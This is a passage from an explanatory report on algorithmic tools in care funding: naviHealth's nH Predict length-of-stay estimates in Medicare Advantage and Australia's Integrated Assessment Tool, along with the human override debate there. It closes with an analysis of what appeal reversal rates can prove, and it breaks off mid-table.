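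The full report is six pages long. It covers the patient's mobility, mental capacity and likely needs, and gives a target discharge date. naviHealth runs the program in the hospital, to gauge what care the patient will need, and again when the patient reaches the nursing home.

The estimate reflects an average, which is a problem for anyone sicker than average. Suppose five similar patients stayed 9, 12, 15, 21 and 28 days. Their average is 17 days, but two of them needed longer, one by 11 days. Unless the coordinator's answers distinguish those two from the other three, the program can't tell which of the five a new patient will resemble. (The real calculation may be more elaborate, as naviHealth has not published it.)

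Past stays are also an imperfect measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told the reporters that some patients leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. naviHealth says its database includes other Medicare Advantage members. If an insurer stopped paying for one of them on day 15 and she went home, the database might record a 15-day stay whether or not she had recovered. naviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the program's accuracy. The 90 percent "error rate" in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, naviHealth's owner, refers to successful appeals, not to the accuracy of the program's predictions.

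Several former employees found the program helpful for understanding a patient's condition. They objected to the way managers used the date.

### From an estimate to the end of payment

The coordinator follows the patient's progress and, as the predicted date approaches, either asks for more days or recommends that payment stop. The medical director, a naviHealth physician, makes the final decision. If the director refuses more days, the patient receives a notice ending payment and can appeal to an outside Medicare contractor.

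One training document told coordinators to mention the tentative date on their first visit and to raise the prediction again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. Coordinators could time that second conversation only if they expected a denial that the medical director had not yet issued.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man with a UnitedHealthcare plan, went through this process in 2022. His estate's lawsuit, *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023), alleges that UnitedHealth used artificial intelligence "in place of real medical professionals". The details of his case come from the plaintiffs.

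Lokken fell at home in May and broke his leg and ankle. In June an orthopaedic doctor put him in a removable boot and ordered intensive physical therapy, according to Medical Economics' *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. Under naviHealth's usual procedure, a coordinator would have entered his injuries, age and living situation, and the program would have produced a discharge date. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped around 20 July, saying he could safely be discharged. But Medscape reports that his physical therapist's notes still described paralysed and weak muscles.

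His family appealed and lost. UnitedHealthcare pointed out that he was feeding himself and needed little help with hygiene and grooming (Brown, 2023). Those reasons are specific to Lokken, so somebody had looked at information about him by the time of the appeal, but they don't address the therapist's concern about his muscles. Lokken stayed in the nursing home and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until his death the following July, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023).

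Neither Medscape nor HEALTH CARE un-covered reports how many days nH Predict had estimated for Lokken, what the coordinator recommended or what the medical director read. Without those facts, his case can't show that the estimate caused the denial.

The records of another Wisconsin patient, Frances Walter, come closer. She was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that number when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, according to records that Ross and Herman obtained. The insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative". The denial came in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth.

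### What documents, staff and lawsuits report

The evidence for the accusations about how managers treated staff varies in strength. The documents and interviews in this table come from Ross and Herman. Medscape reports the lawsuits' claims, as does CBS News in *Lawsuits take aim at use of AI tool by health insurance companies*.

| Reported practice | Evidence | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators had to keep nursing home stays within 3 percent of the predicted days in 2022, and within 1 percent in 2023 | **Document:** internal performance goals and a 2023 staff presentation | The 1 percent target uses company-wide data and is one of several measures |
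| Coordinators who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal | **Testimony:** former employees. **Allegation:** lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana | Reviews of employees consider many factors |
| Medical directors overruled coordinators who said patients still needed intravenous drugs | **Document:** internal messages from 2021 | A senior manager said the company was unaware of the complaints |
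| Staff withheld the program's reports from families | **Testimony:** a lawyer for patients. **Allegation:** the UnitedHealth lawsuit, which says staff had orders not to share them | naviHealth routinely shares the findings, if not the report |

The documents show that the targets existed, but the evidence that people were fired for missing them comes from former staff. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late. Her case therefore doesn't show whether naviHealth would have fired someone who missed only the length-of-stay target.

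The dispute about withheld reports is partly about what counts as sharing. Coordinators had instructions in the training document to discuss the predictions with patients, so naviHealth did not generally hide the date. But Gloria Bent, whose husband was recovering from brain surgery, said a naviHealth employee gave her a discharge date by telephone without mentioning an algorithm or how the date was calculated. A family in her position could object to the date but could not check whether the coordinator had entered the right diagnosis.

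### What a 1 percent target does

The target applied to the total days for all of a coordinator's patients. If the program estimated 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total. One patient could stay five days longer than estimated if the others' stays were four days shorter in total. naviHealth was therefore right that the target did not fix the length of any one patient's stay.

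The 1 percent allowance left little room, however. One coordinator had 27 patients. If each had an estimate of 17 days, the total would be 459 days and the allowance about four and a half days for all of them together. LeadingAge, a group representing nursing homes and other providers, described a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. Covering those 16 days would have taken more than three times that allowance.

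The 2023 goal also counted "short stays", which the 2022 document did not mention. These include the stays of patients who quickly return to hospital. If naviHealth credited their unused days to the total, the new target was less strict than the change from 3 to 1 percent suggests, and a coordinator's figures would have improved when a patient became ill enough to go back to hospital.

A total close to the prediction would not prove that anybody lost care. If nH Predict is accurate on average, reviewers who ignore it will also end up near its total. Managers also did not always get the result they wanted. The coordinators in the 2023 presentation met the target early in the year but exceeded it in the summer.

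The response to requests for more time is better evidence of pressure. Lynch and other coordinators said most such requests failed. When a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery couldn't manage the stairs at home, a manager told Lynch to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. Lynch thought Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay in his case, so the refusal may have been correct. Another training document suggested that when a nurse said a patient was unsafe to leave, coordinators should point to the comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth says the question was meant to elicit evidence, but it also made the prediction the starting point and left the nurse to disprove it.

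### How both sides can be partly right

naviHealth's position is that nH Predict "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide for planning care. Its length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only", a spokesman told KFF Health News. UnitedHealth adds that medical directors make all adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria.

The reported target applied to coordinators, who could not deny anything. Ross and Herman do not report a target for medical directors. Suppose a coordinator who is already over the target thinks a woman needs five more days. The coordinator could write that she walks 50 feet with help, loses her balance on stairs and lives alone, and ask for the extra time, or could mention only the 50 feet and recommend that payment stop. A medical director who relied on the shorter version could apply Medicare's criteria honestly and end payment. The decision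 would not mention the prediction, so the company's statement would be true in a narrow sense. But the target would have influenced what the director knew, which is the critics' main point.

The 2021 messages describe a different failure, in which medical directors overruled coordinators who had clearly recorded that patients were not ready to leave. When staff complained about one director, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth says it trains its medical directors to read every document. If the supervisor was right, this director had the authority to disagree with the program but lacked the information needed to do so.

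Walter's case is harder to reconcile with naviHealth's statement, because the medical director cited the estimate when arguing that her coverage should end.

Humana, which also hired naviHealth, told CBS News that it keeps a "human in the loop" whenever it uses AI, and has said separately that only physician medical directors issue denials. Both statements could be true even if every coordinator at naviHealth worked under a 1 percent target. Testing them would again require records of individual cases that show the estimate, the coordinator's recommendation and the director's decision.

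### The Senate subcommittee's figures

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, has the most detailed public figures on denials of post-acute care. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of records from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members. The records include minutes, emails, training material, contracts and yearly denial counts.

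UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care barely moved, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent over the same period. The increase was steepest for nursing homes that provide skilled care:

| Share of requests for skilled nursing denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
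| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

For UnitedHealthcare, that means about 3,000 refusals in 2019 and 34,000 in 2022. All these rates concern permission to enter a facility, not how often an insurer ended payment for someone already there, so they can't be used to test whether the length-of-stay targets shortened stays.

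The increase coincided with automation. In early 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. According to minutes from April, testing had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The committee tentatively approved the model the next month. The company also moved its post-acute care to naviHealth during 2021, and 2022 was the first full year under naviHealth.

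The figures do not show that automation caused the increase. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing had almost tripled in 2020, before either change. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet its rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019. Its temporary suspensions of prior authorization during the pandemic complicate that comparison. CVS had the highest denial rate every year but no comparable rise.

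The committee's minutes also attribute the extra denials in testing to evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. If so, the software may have helped staff catch requests that Medicare's rules did not support. The minutes alone are not enough to establish whether those denials were right.

A January 2022 presentation seems to connect nH Predict directly to admissions. It describes a coordinator completing the program's questions "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the program decided admissions. Nobody could establish who had written the notes.

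Humana's records show that denials can rise without any evidence that a computer was involved. Its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat critically ill patients for extended periods, rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022. In late 2021 it had trained more than 100 reviewers with material that stressed the high cost of these hospitals. Again, the timing is weak evidence that the training caused the rise, and starting from 2020 makes the rise look especially large, since the rate had been 57.3 percent in 2019.

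The subcommittee's staff called the figures troubling whether they resulted from predictive technology or human discretion. They also doubted that internal records would show informal pressure on employees, so former employees are an important source.

### Changes since 2023

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. It dropped the naviHealth name in October 2023 as part of a wider rebranding, according to HealthLeaders' *UnitedHealth discontinues a controversial brand amid scrutiny of algorithmic care denials* (2023). The business became part of Optum Home & Community, although an undated Optum web page, *Home and Community*, still lists "naviHealth Post-acute Care Solutions". The old name also remains in court papers, including UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

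One current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that in the summer of 2023 naviHealth stopped using the algorithm to screen requests for nursing home admission. naviHealth would say only that it did not use the program to make coverage decisions.

Until November 2023, internal rules also barred frontline clinicians from approving skilled nursing for many permanent nursing home residents, people with dementia and people with wounds. They had to send these requests to a physician, who usually refused them, according to staff. naviHealth disputed that description and said the cases needed a doctor because they were complex. The clinicians were told in a document from 8 November that they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters". naviHealth said an internal review, not pressure from regulators, had prompted the change.

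In April 2025 UnitedHealthcare stopped requiring prior authorization and ongoing reviews for home health services managed by the renamed business in more than 30 states, as BenefitsPRO (2025) reported. The change did not cover nursing home stays, so it does not show whether UnitedHealth still uses nH Predict for those stays or still judges coordinators by the predicted number of days.

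## A reviewer forbidden to change the result: aged care assessments in Australia

Unlike naviHealth's coordinators, who could request more days for a patient, the professionals who assess older Australians for care at home cannot raise a person's funding, even when they are sure it is too low. Since November 2025, they have interviewed the person, entered the answers into a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool, and accepted the funding level it calculates. The federal health department's own manual states this prohibition, so the dispute is over whether it is justified and whether the department was open about it.

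### From an interview to one of eight levels

The money comes from Support at Home, a federal programme that subsidises services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening so that people can stay out of nursing homes. It has eight levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times. Moving up or down one level changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The average difference between levels is about A$9,600.

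The assessor asks about the person's physical, mental and social situation and, if the answers warrant it, adds one or more of 11 established clinical tests, such as those for mobility, memory or depression. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a level. According to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the calculation first covers what the person can do, then how well their needs are already met, and finally "compounding factors" that make one person harder to support than another with the same abilities.

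A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, a human "assessment delegate" approves a person's access to care and decides the level, following criteria in the rules. In practice, the delegate receives a level that the tool has already worked out.

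Suppose an assessor visits an 84-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. In the morning, while his medicine is working, he walks to the door and makes tea, but by evening he can't get out of his chair. The assessor answers every question as accurately as the form permits, and the tool assigns him level 4. She has met many such patients and thinks he needs level 5. She must accept level 4 even though she saw him in person, had time to talk to him and knows why his case is difficult.

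### How the override disappeared

In 2023 it was still undecided whether a person would make the final decision. The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial from April that year, then hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the data. The firm understood that further testing would help determine how far a human decision-maker would keep final responsibility for funding.

Their approval was narrow. They mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system that ran alongside human funding decisions in its first year, and they thought it prudent to run the system this way for a while before it affected anyone's funding. They wrote that their review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. They also noted that assessors had used three of the clinical tests, two for incontinence and one for depression,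 in under 3 percent of cases each (fewer than about 660 people). That was probably because few people met the criteria.

The government settled the question as part of the 2024–25 Budget process, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. In October 2025, officials were still working out what to tell assessors. On 14 October they circulated "dot points on override". On 19 October, less than two weeks before the launch, one official warned that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out most of the exchange before releasing it, including any explanation of that remark.

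On 31 October, the day before Support at Home began, the department issued version 8.1 of its assessment manual. A notice to staff listed the override among the important changes since version 8. Assessors could still override the tool's result to recommend a nursing home, transition care or a short-term programme such as end-of-life care. They were not to use the override to change someone's ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

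The same day, managers telephoned the organisations that employ assessors, using a set of talking points. These described the change as a clarification, which suggests that assessors had never had the wider power, but also as limits that applied "now", which suggests that they had just lost it. Aged Care Guide treats the change as a removal, and so did the department in private. One question it prepared an answer for began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

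In its prepared answer, the department said that assessors "play a critical role" by using their clinical judgement to complete the assessment. They do play that role in the interview, where they decide which tests to run and how to record a man who can move around in the morning but is helpless by evening. But the question was about the result, and for that the department relied on the 22,000 trial assessments and a promise to monitor the algorithm.

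The override button stayed in the software. Assessors who used it would have to give a reason, and the department planned to monitor for uses that broke the new guidance and raise them with assessment organisations "as part of our contract management activities". It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. The obstacle to changing a result was therefore the guidance, enforced through contracts, rather than the software. The department may also have a record of every assessor who tried to change a level after 1 November and why, which would be better evidence of disagreement than complaints reported in newspapers.

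The department told assessment organisations that it was following "clear legal guidance". In its view, section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets such specific criteria for each level that no one can approve a different level. In *Senate Speech*, opposition senator Scarr (2026) said he had looked up the section and found no reference to overriding anything. He sits on the committee that examined the rules, and he said nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would stop assessors from overruling the tool.

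A rule can prevent officials from overriding a result without mentioning overrides. If the rule lists the conditions for level 4 and the man with Parkinson's disease meets them, an official has no obvious power to award level 5. Scarr's complaint about the process is harder to answer, because a committee reading a list of criteria may not realise that the list also ends a professional's discretion.

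### The government's case

There is a serious argument for a fixed result. If assessors could change levels, the man's funding would depend partly on who visited him. A generous assessor might give him level 5 and a strict one level 4, a difference of thousands of dollars a year for the same needs. Because money is limited, a higher level for him could also leave less for people still in the queue. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department has described standardisation as a way to allocate support consistently and equitably.

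A consistent formula that gives too little weight to bad evenings will do so for everyone who has them. Hindustan Times reports that the designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support a set of answers called for, and that no public study shows whether the resulting levels match the care people turn out to need. The same article raises the possibility that the algorithm systematically gives less support than experts would, but includes no measurement of the gap. Assessors can still differ, but now in the interview, where one may record "needs some help" and another "needs help" for the same man.

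The department also argues that people can ask for a review. The older person, or a supporter registered to act for them, has 28 days after receiving the decision to write to the department. Aged Care Guide lists the outcomes of 541 requests. The department confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, people withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 requests had no legal standing.

Those 132 changes show that the level isn't final for everyone, but not why reviewers changed it. A reviewer might have found that the assessor had entered a wrong answer, or might have decided that correct answers had produced the wrong level. The second reason would be hard to reconcile with the department's position that the rules permit no other level. The man with Parkinson's disease would need the second kind of review, because his answers were right.

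He would also have to know that something was wrong. Hindustan Times points out that people often don't know the reasoning behind the level they receive. Only the assessor is certain to have seen both him and the result, but according to the department's prepared answers, the client or supporter requests the reconsideration. A delegate can ask for a correction within 42 days, but only if somebody has found an error.

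### Inputs and decisions

The dispute reached the House of Representatives on 9 February 2026. Monique Ryan, an independent member and a doctor, asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). She told him that experienced clinicians could not override the algorithm. Other critics have also compared the assessments to Robodebt, although here, unlike under Robodebt, an assessor meets the person.

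The department responded to complaints about wrong results by attributing the errors to assessors. It reasoned that the tool only processes what they enter, so a wrong level means that someone entered a wrong answer. Ryan said the department had "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The publication itself criticised the department for forbidding assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then blaming them for those mistakes.

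The department is right about some cases. If an assessor skips the memory test, a person with dementia may receive too little, and changing the formula would not help. But controlling the answers gives an assessor control over the decision only if honest answers always lead to the right level. In the invented case they don't, because the assessor can get the man to level 5 only by falsely recording that he cannot make tea in the morning. A conscientious assessor won't do that, and one who does will spoil the data that the department says it uses to monitor and update the algorithm.

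### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

Anderson agreed with the department that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. But according to Orange City Life, he said the department, which had helped design that law, might still not "understand key components of the legal framework it created" and had not understood what framework it was meant to create. The October emails, in which officials debated questions of authority days before the launch, are consistent with his criticism.

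**Transparency.** The report describes the tool as a "technological black box" because no meaningful public explanation shows how answers become a result. A year earlier, a department official had argued in an email that the algorithm was "not a black box model", so independent experts could examine it. The official acknowledged in the same email that the rules set out only the first two stages of the calculation and left out the equations for the compounding factors. Both descriptions are fair, because an expert who had the equations could check them, but the public didn't have them.

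The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, twenty days before the report came out. Anderson welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outsiders could use it to reproduce results. An independent statistician could test this by applying the published rules to a few hundred completed assessments, with the names removed, and checking whether they produce the same levels. The report also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, on explaining automated decisions and on auditing them.

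**Trials and consultation.** The department repeatedly cites 22,000 assessments in defence of the tool. In its reply to Anderson, it also cited more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian report, he found that government statements gave the impression that the trials and consultations concerned the current model, although nobody was meaningfully consulted on it. Health officials had already told a Senate hearing that nobody was consulted on the final algorithm.

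The large numbers of assessments are good evidence that the department had plenty of data about older people's needs. But both sets were completed before the November 2025 prohibition, so they can't show whether it was safe to remove the override. Taylor Fry had declined to answer that question in its review of the first set.

The department did not check that all assessors had the clinical qualifications they are required to hold, and did not make the organisations that employ them meet the quality controls in their contracts. This finding weakens the case for the override, which assumes that the person overriding knows more than the formula. It also weakens the department's case for the formula, which depends entirely on what the same assessors enter.

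The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically right or how often they were wrong, so Orange City Life's summary that many outcomes were inappropriate shouldn't be read as a measured error rate. The report does include individual complaints, and SocialMag describes one in which a woman with a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Her case suggests that the priority setting can go badly wrong.

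Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important is to change the law so that assessment delegates can substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He also asked for a thorough review of the legislation and of the rules behind the algorithm, an independent clinical evaluation, better explanations of how to challenge a decision, and stronger audits. The department "noted" the recommendation to let delegates override the tool, which does not commit it to any action, and referred to its own narrower process for complex cases.

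### Fixes in place and fixes promised

By the time the report appeared, the government had been under pressure to restore human judgement for months. In early June 2026 it was planning a "rapid review" of how the tool sets priorities, and The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that the review would exclude human oversight. Labor, the governing party, opposed a bill to restore the override, but the Senate passed it on 2 July. According to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026), Rae now promised a new layer of human intervention, which the government would develop over the winter.

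| Route | Who can use it | What it can change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Assessment delegate, within 42 days | An error in the assessment | Available since the launch |
| Reconsideration | The older person or a registered supporter, within 28 days | The level | Available since the launch |
| Editing function | Assessor | The answers, after the assessment | Announced in July 2026 |
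| Review in exceptional circumstances | Assessor, by referring the case to the department | The result, in exceptional cases | Expected to begin in January 2027 |
| Override bill | Qualified assessor | A level or priority that is too low | Passed the Senate on 2 July 2026; not law when the Senate committee issued its interim report |

The editing function lets assessors change answers after an assessment. This helps when the assessor misheard something or the family mentions a fall the next day, but it doesn't help the man with Parkinson's disease, whose answers need no editing. In The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, an expert says the function creates inefficiencies and avoids the deeper questions about the tool. It could also increase the incentive to distort answers, since an assessor who sees a level 4 result can now go back and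 change them.

The government announced the review route on 16 October. It would allow an assessor's objection to change the result, but only the department could make the change, and Anderson doubted that this was enough. The route's usefulness will depend on what counts as exceptional. Parkinson's disease is common among people of 84, so an official could reasonably call the man's case ordinary and leave him one level below what he needs.

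The bill, which the opposition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored jointly, would go furthest. It would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. It would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment (HelloCare, 2026).

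On that description, assessors could use the override only to raise a person's funding. That protects people from getting too little, which is what most of the complaints are about, but no reductions would offset the increases. If assessors raised 10,000 people by one average step, the extra funding would cost about A$96 million a year. That spending may be justified, but it helps explain why a government with a limited budget would rather decide the exceptions itself. To become law, the bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

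A Senate committee has been examining Support at Home as a whole. It was due to report by 24 November 2026 but issued an interim report and extended its inquiry to November 2027. According to HeadTopics, the interim report makes 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to permit human intervention "at the point of assessment". This wording would give the power to the person who has met the applicant rather than to an official who reads the file weeks later. Labor's senators held back their views until the final report. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent official who oversees the system, had sent the committee a separate list of 19 recommendations in July (*Our submission to the Support at Home Senate inquiry*, 2026).

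The government has also ordered an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, and expects to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The review could measure what Anderson's investigation did not attempt to measure, by having qualified clinicians assess a sample of people without seeing the tool's result and then comparing their levels with the tool's. If the clinicians disagreed with one another as much as with the tool, the department's argument for consistency would be much stronger. If they agreed among themselves that the tool's levels were too low, the rule that stops them from saying so in an individual case would be hard to defend.

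## What reversal rates and error figures can prove

When older Australians challenged an aged care assessment and the health department ruled on the request, it changed or set aside the decision 59 percent of the time. That does not mean 59 percent of all assessments were wrong, because most older people never asked for a second look. The same caution applies to American insurers, whose reversal rates are often higher. (A reversal rate is the share of challenged decisions that end in the person's favour.)

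### Who appeals, and why appeals succeed

People decide whether to appeal. A woman whose doctor thinks she can't safely go home has a strong reason to challenge a refusal to pay for a nursing home, while a patient who had doubts about a treatment may not appeal when it is denied. If most people behave like these two, appealed denials are more likely to be wrong than other denials, and the reversal rate overstates the share of all denials that are wrong.

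The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because people with strong cases may not appeal. Someone with dementia and no relatives nearby may have an excellent case but be unable to make it. Delay also discourages appeals, since a family that can't wait may pay for the care or take the patient home. Insurers took six days on average to decide appeals over nursing home admission, and 17 percent of decisions took ten days or more, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*.

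A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. Suppose a hospital asks an insurer to pay for a nursing home stay but forgets to attach the therapist's notes. The insurer refuses, the hospital appeals with the notes, and the insurer approves. The patient needed the care all along, but the first file didn't prove it. Healthcare Dive reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says many denials result from such paperwork problems. This excuse is weaker if the reviewer could have asked the hospital for the notes.

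An insurer may also reverse a denial for tactical reasons. In Medicare Advantage, an appeal that the insurer rejects goes to an independent reviewer, and being overruled hurts the plan's star rating, a public measure of its quality. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might therefore prefer to reverse its own denials on appeal.

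### The range that the two rates allow

The appeal rate (the share of denials that people challenge) and the reversal rate together set limits on how many denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 12 percent of the denials, and 80 percent of the appeals succeed. That makes 120 appeals, of which 96 succeed and 24 fail. Nobody challenges the other 880 denials.

Count every reversal as an error and every failed appeal as a correct denial. If all 880 unchallenged denials were right, 96 of the 1,000 were wrong. If all 880 were wrong, the total is 976. The true share therefore lies between 9.6 and 97.6 percent. With an appeal rate *a* and a reversal rate *r*, the general rule is:

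- lowest possible share of wrong denials: a × r
- highest possible share of wrong denials: a × r + (1 − a)

The gap between the two bounds is 1 − a, so it depends only on the share of people who appeal. Even if all 120 appeals had succeeded, the range would be 12 to 100 percent.

Both assumptions can be wrong. If a third of the 96 successful appeals depended on new documents, and the original denials were reasonable without them, the lower limit drops to 6.4 percent. If appeal reviewers wrongly rejected some of the other 24, the upper limit rises. An independent reviewer later judged that Cigna's appeal doctor had made that kind of mistake over Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test.

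### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

The families of Gene Lokken and another UnitedHealthcare member, Dale Tetzloff, alleged in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had "a 90% error rate". The claim spread through news reports such as CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* and circulated again on social media in 2026.

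In paragraph 38 of the complaint, the families alleged "upon information and belief" that internal appeals and federal administrative law judges reversed over 90 percent of "patient claim denials". The legal phrase means that a party believes something without claiming first-hand knowledge of it. The paragraph doesn't give the number of appeals.

The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. The appeal rate for Medicare Advantage is more than 50 times higher. HEALTH CARE un-covered correctly explains that the 90 percent figure refers to reversed denials, but the same article repeats the 0.2 percent figure and reports a Medicare Advantage appeal rate of about 12 percent.

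Even if both figures were right, they would show almost nothing about the denials that patients didn't appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18 to 99.98 percent.

The figure also does not measure how well nH Predict estimates the length of a stay. To calculate an error rate for those estimates, someone would have to decide how far off an estimate must be to count as an error. They would also need to know how long patients needed care, not just how long they stayed, since a stay can end because payment stops.

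In its September 2026 answer to the amended complaint, UnitedHealth Group denied the allegations. It also objected that one passage about denials appeared to use data for the entire Medicare Advantage market rather than for its own plans.

### What insurers reported for 2024

Medicare Advantage insurers must report their prior authorization decisions and appeals to CMS. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that they decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7 percent) in whole or in part. Patients and their providers appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials. That comes to about 380,000 successful appeals, while 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. If the appeal decisions were all correct, between 9.3 and 97.8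 percent of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unchallenged ones were.

People appealed only 7.5 percent of denials in 2019 and have appealed more since then, but the reversal rate stayed above 80 percent every year. If people had been appealing only the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the rate should have fallen. This is weak evidence that some of the unchallenged denials would also have been reversed. But enrolment grew by half over the same period, so insurers may also have been deciding a different mix of requests.

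A low reversal rate doesn't prove that an insurer decides carefully. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan overturned 51 percent of appealed denials, the lowest share among the insurers KFF compared, but its members appealed only 1.6 percent of denials. If every denial had been appealed, the share overturned could have been anywhere from 0.8 to 99.2 percent.

### The inspector general and the 97 percent

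The data that insurers report to CMS do not show which type of service was requested, such as a nursing home stay or a scan. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which investigates federal health programmes, therefore looked at post-acute care separately. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The sample was 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The office compared how often the insurers denied requests, how often people appealed and how often the appeals succeeded.

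The insurers denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95 percent of the appealed denials. naviHealth, which handled half of the requests for the insurers, denied 14 percent. Insurers that did the work themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent. The insurers overturned 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

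The 97 percent does not confirm the 90 percent in the lawsuit. The lawsuit is about insurers ending payment for patients already receiving care, while HHS OIG counted only requests to enter a nursing home. Its report did not cover later requests to continue care, which average two to four per stay, according to LeadingAge. LeadingAge blames naviHealth's "algorithm or AI tools" for the reversals, but that may be wrong, since naviHealth had reportedly stopped using the algorithm to screen admissions a year before the period HHS OIG examined.

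UnitedHealth received 42 percent of the appeals and reversed its denials in 99.7 percent of them, according to Healthcare Dive. At that rate, the company was hardly separating strong cases from weak ones. Either almost everyone who appealed was right, or UnitedHealth was reluctant to defend its denials. The other 18 insurers must together have reversed about 92 percent of the denials appealed to them, so UnitedHealth alone does not account for the high overall rate.

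A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, gives reversal rates for two more expensive kinds of care, and the appeal rates come from KFF. The last two columns show the formula's result for each kind of care.

| Type of request | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest share of denials that were wrong | Highest share |
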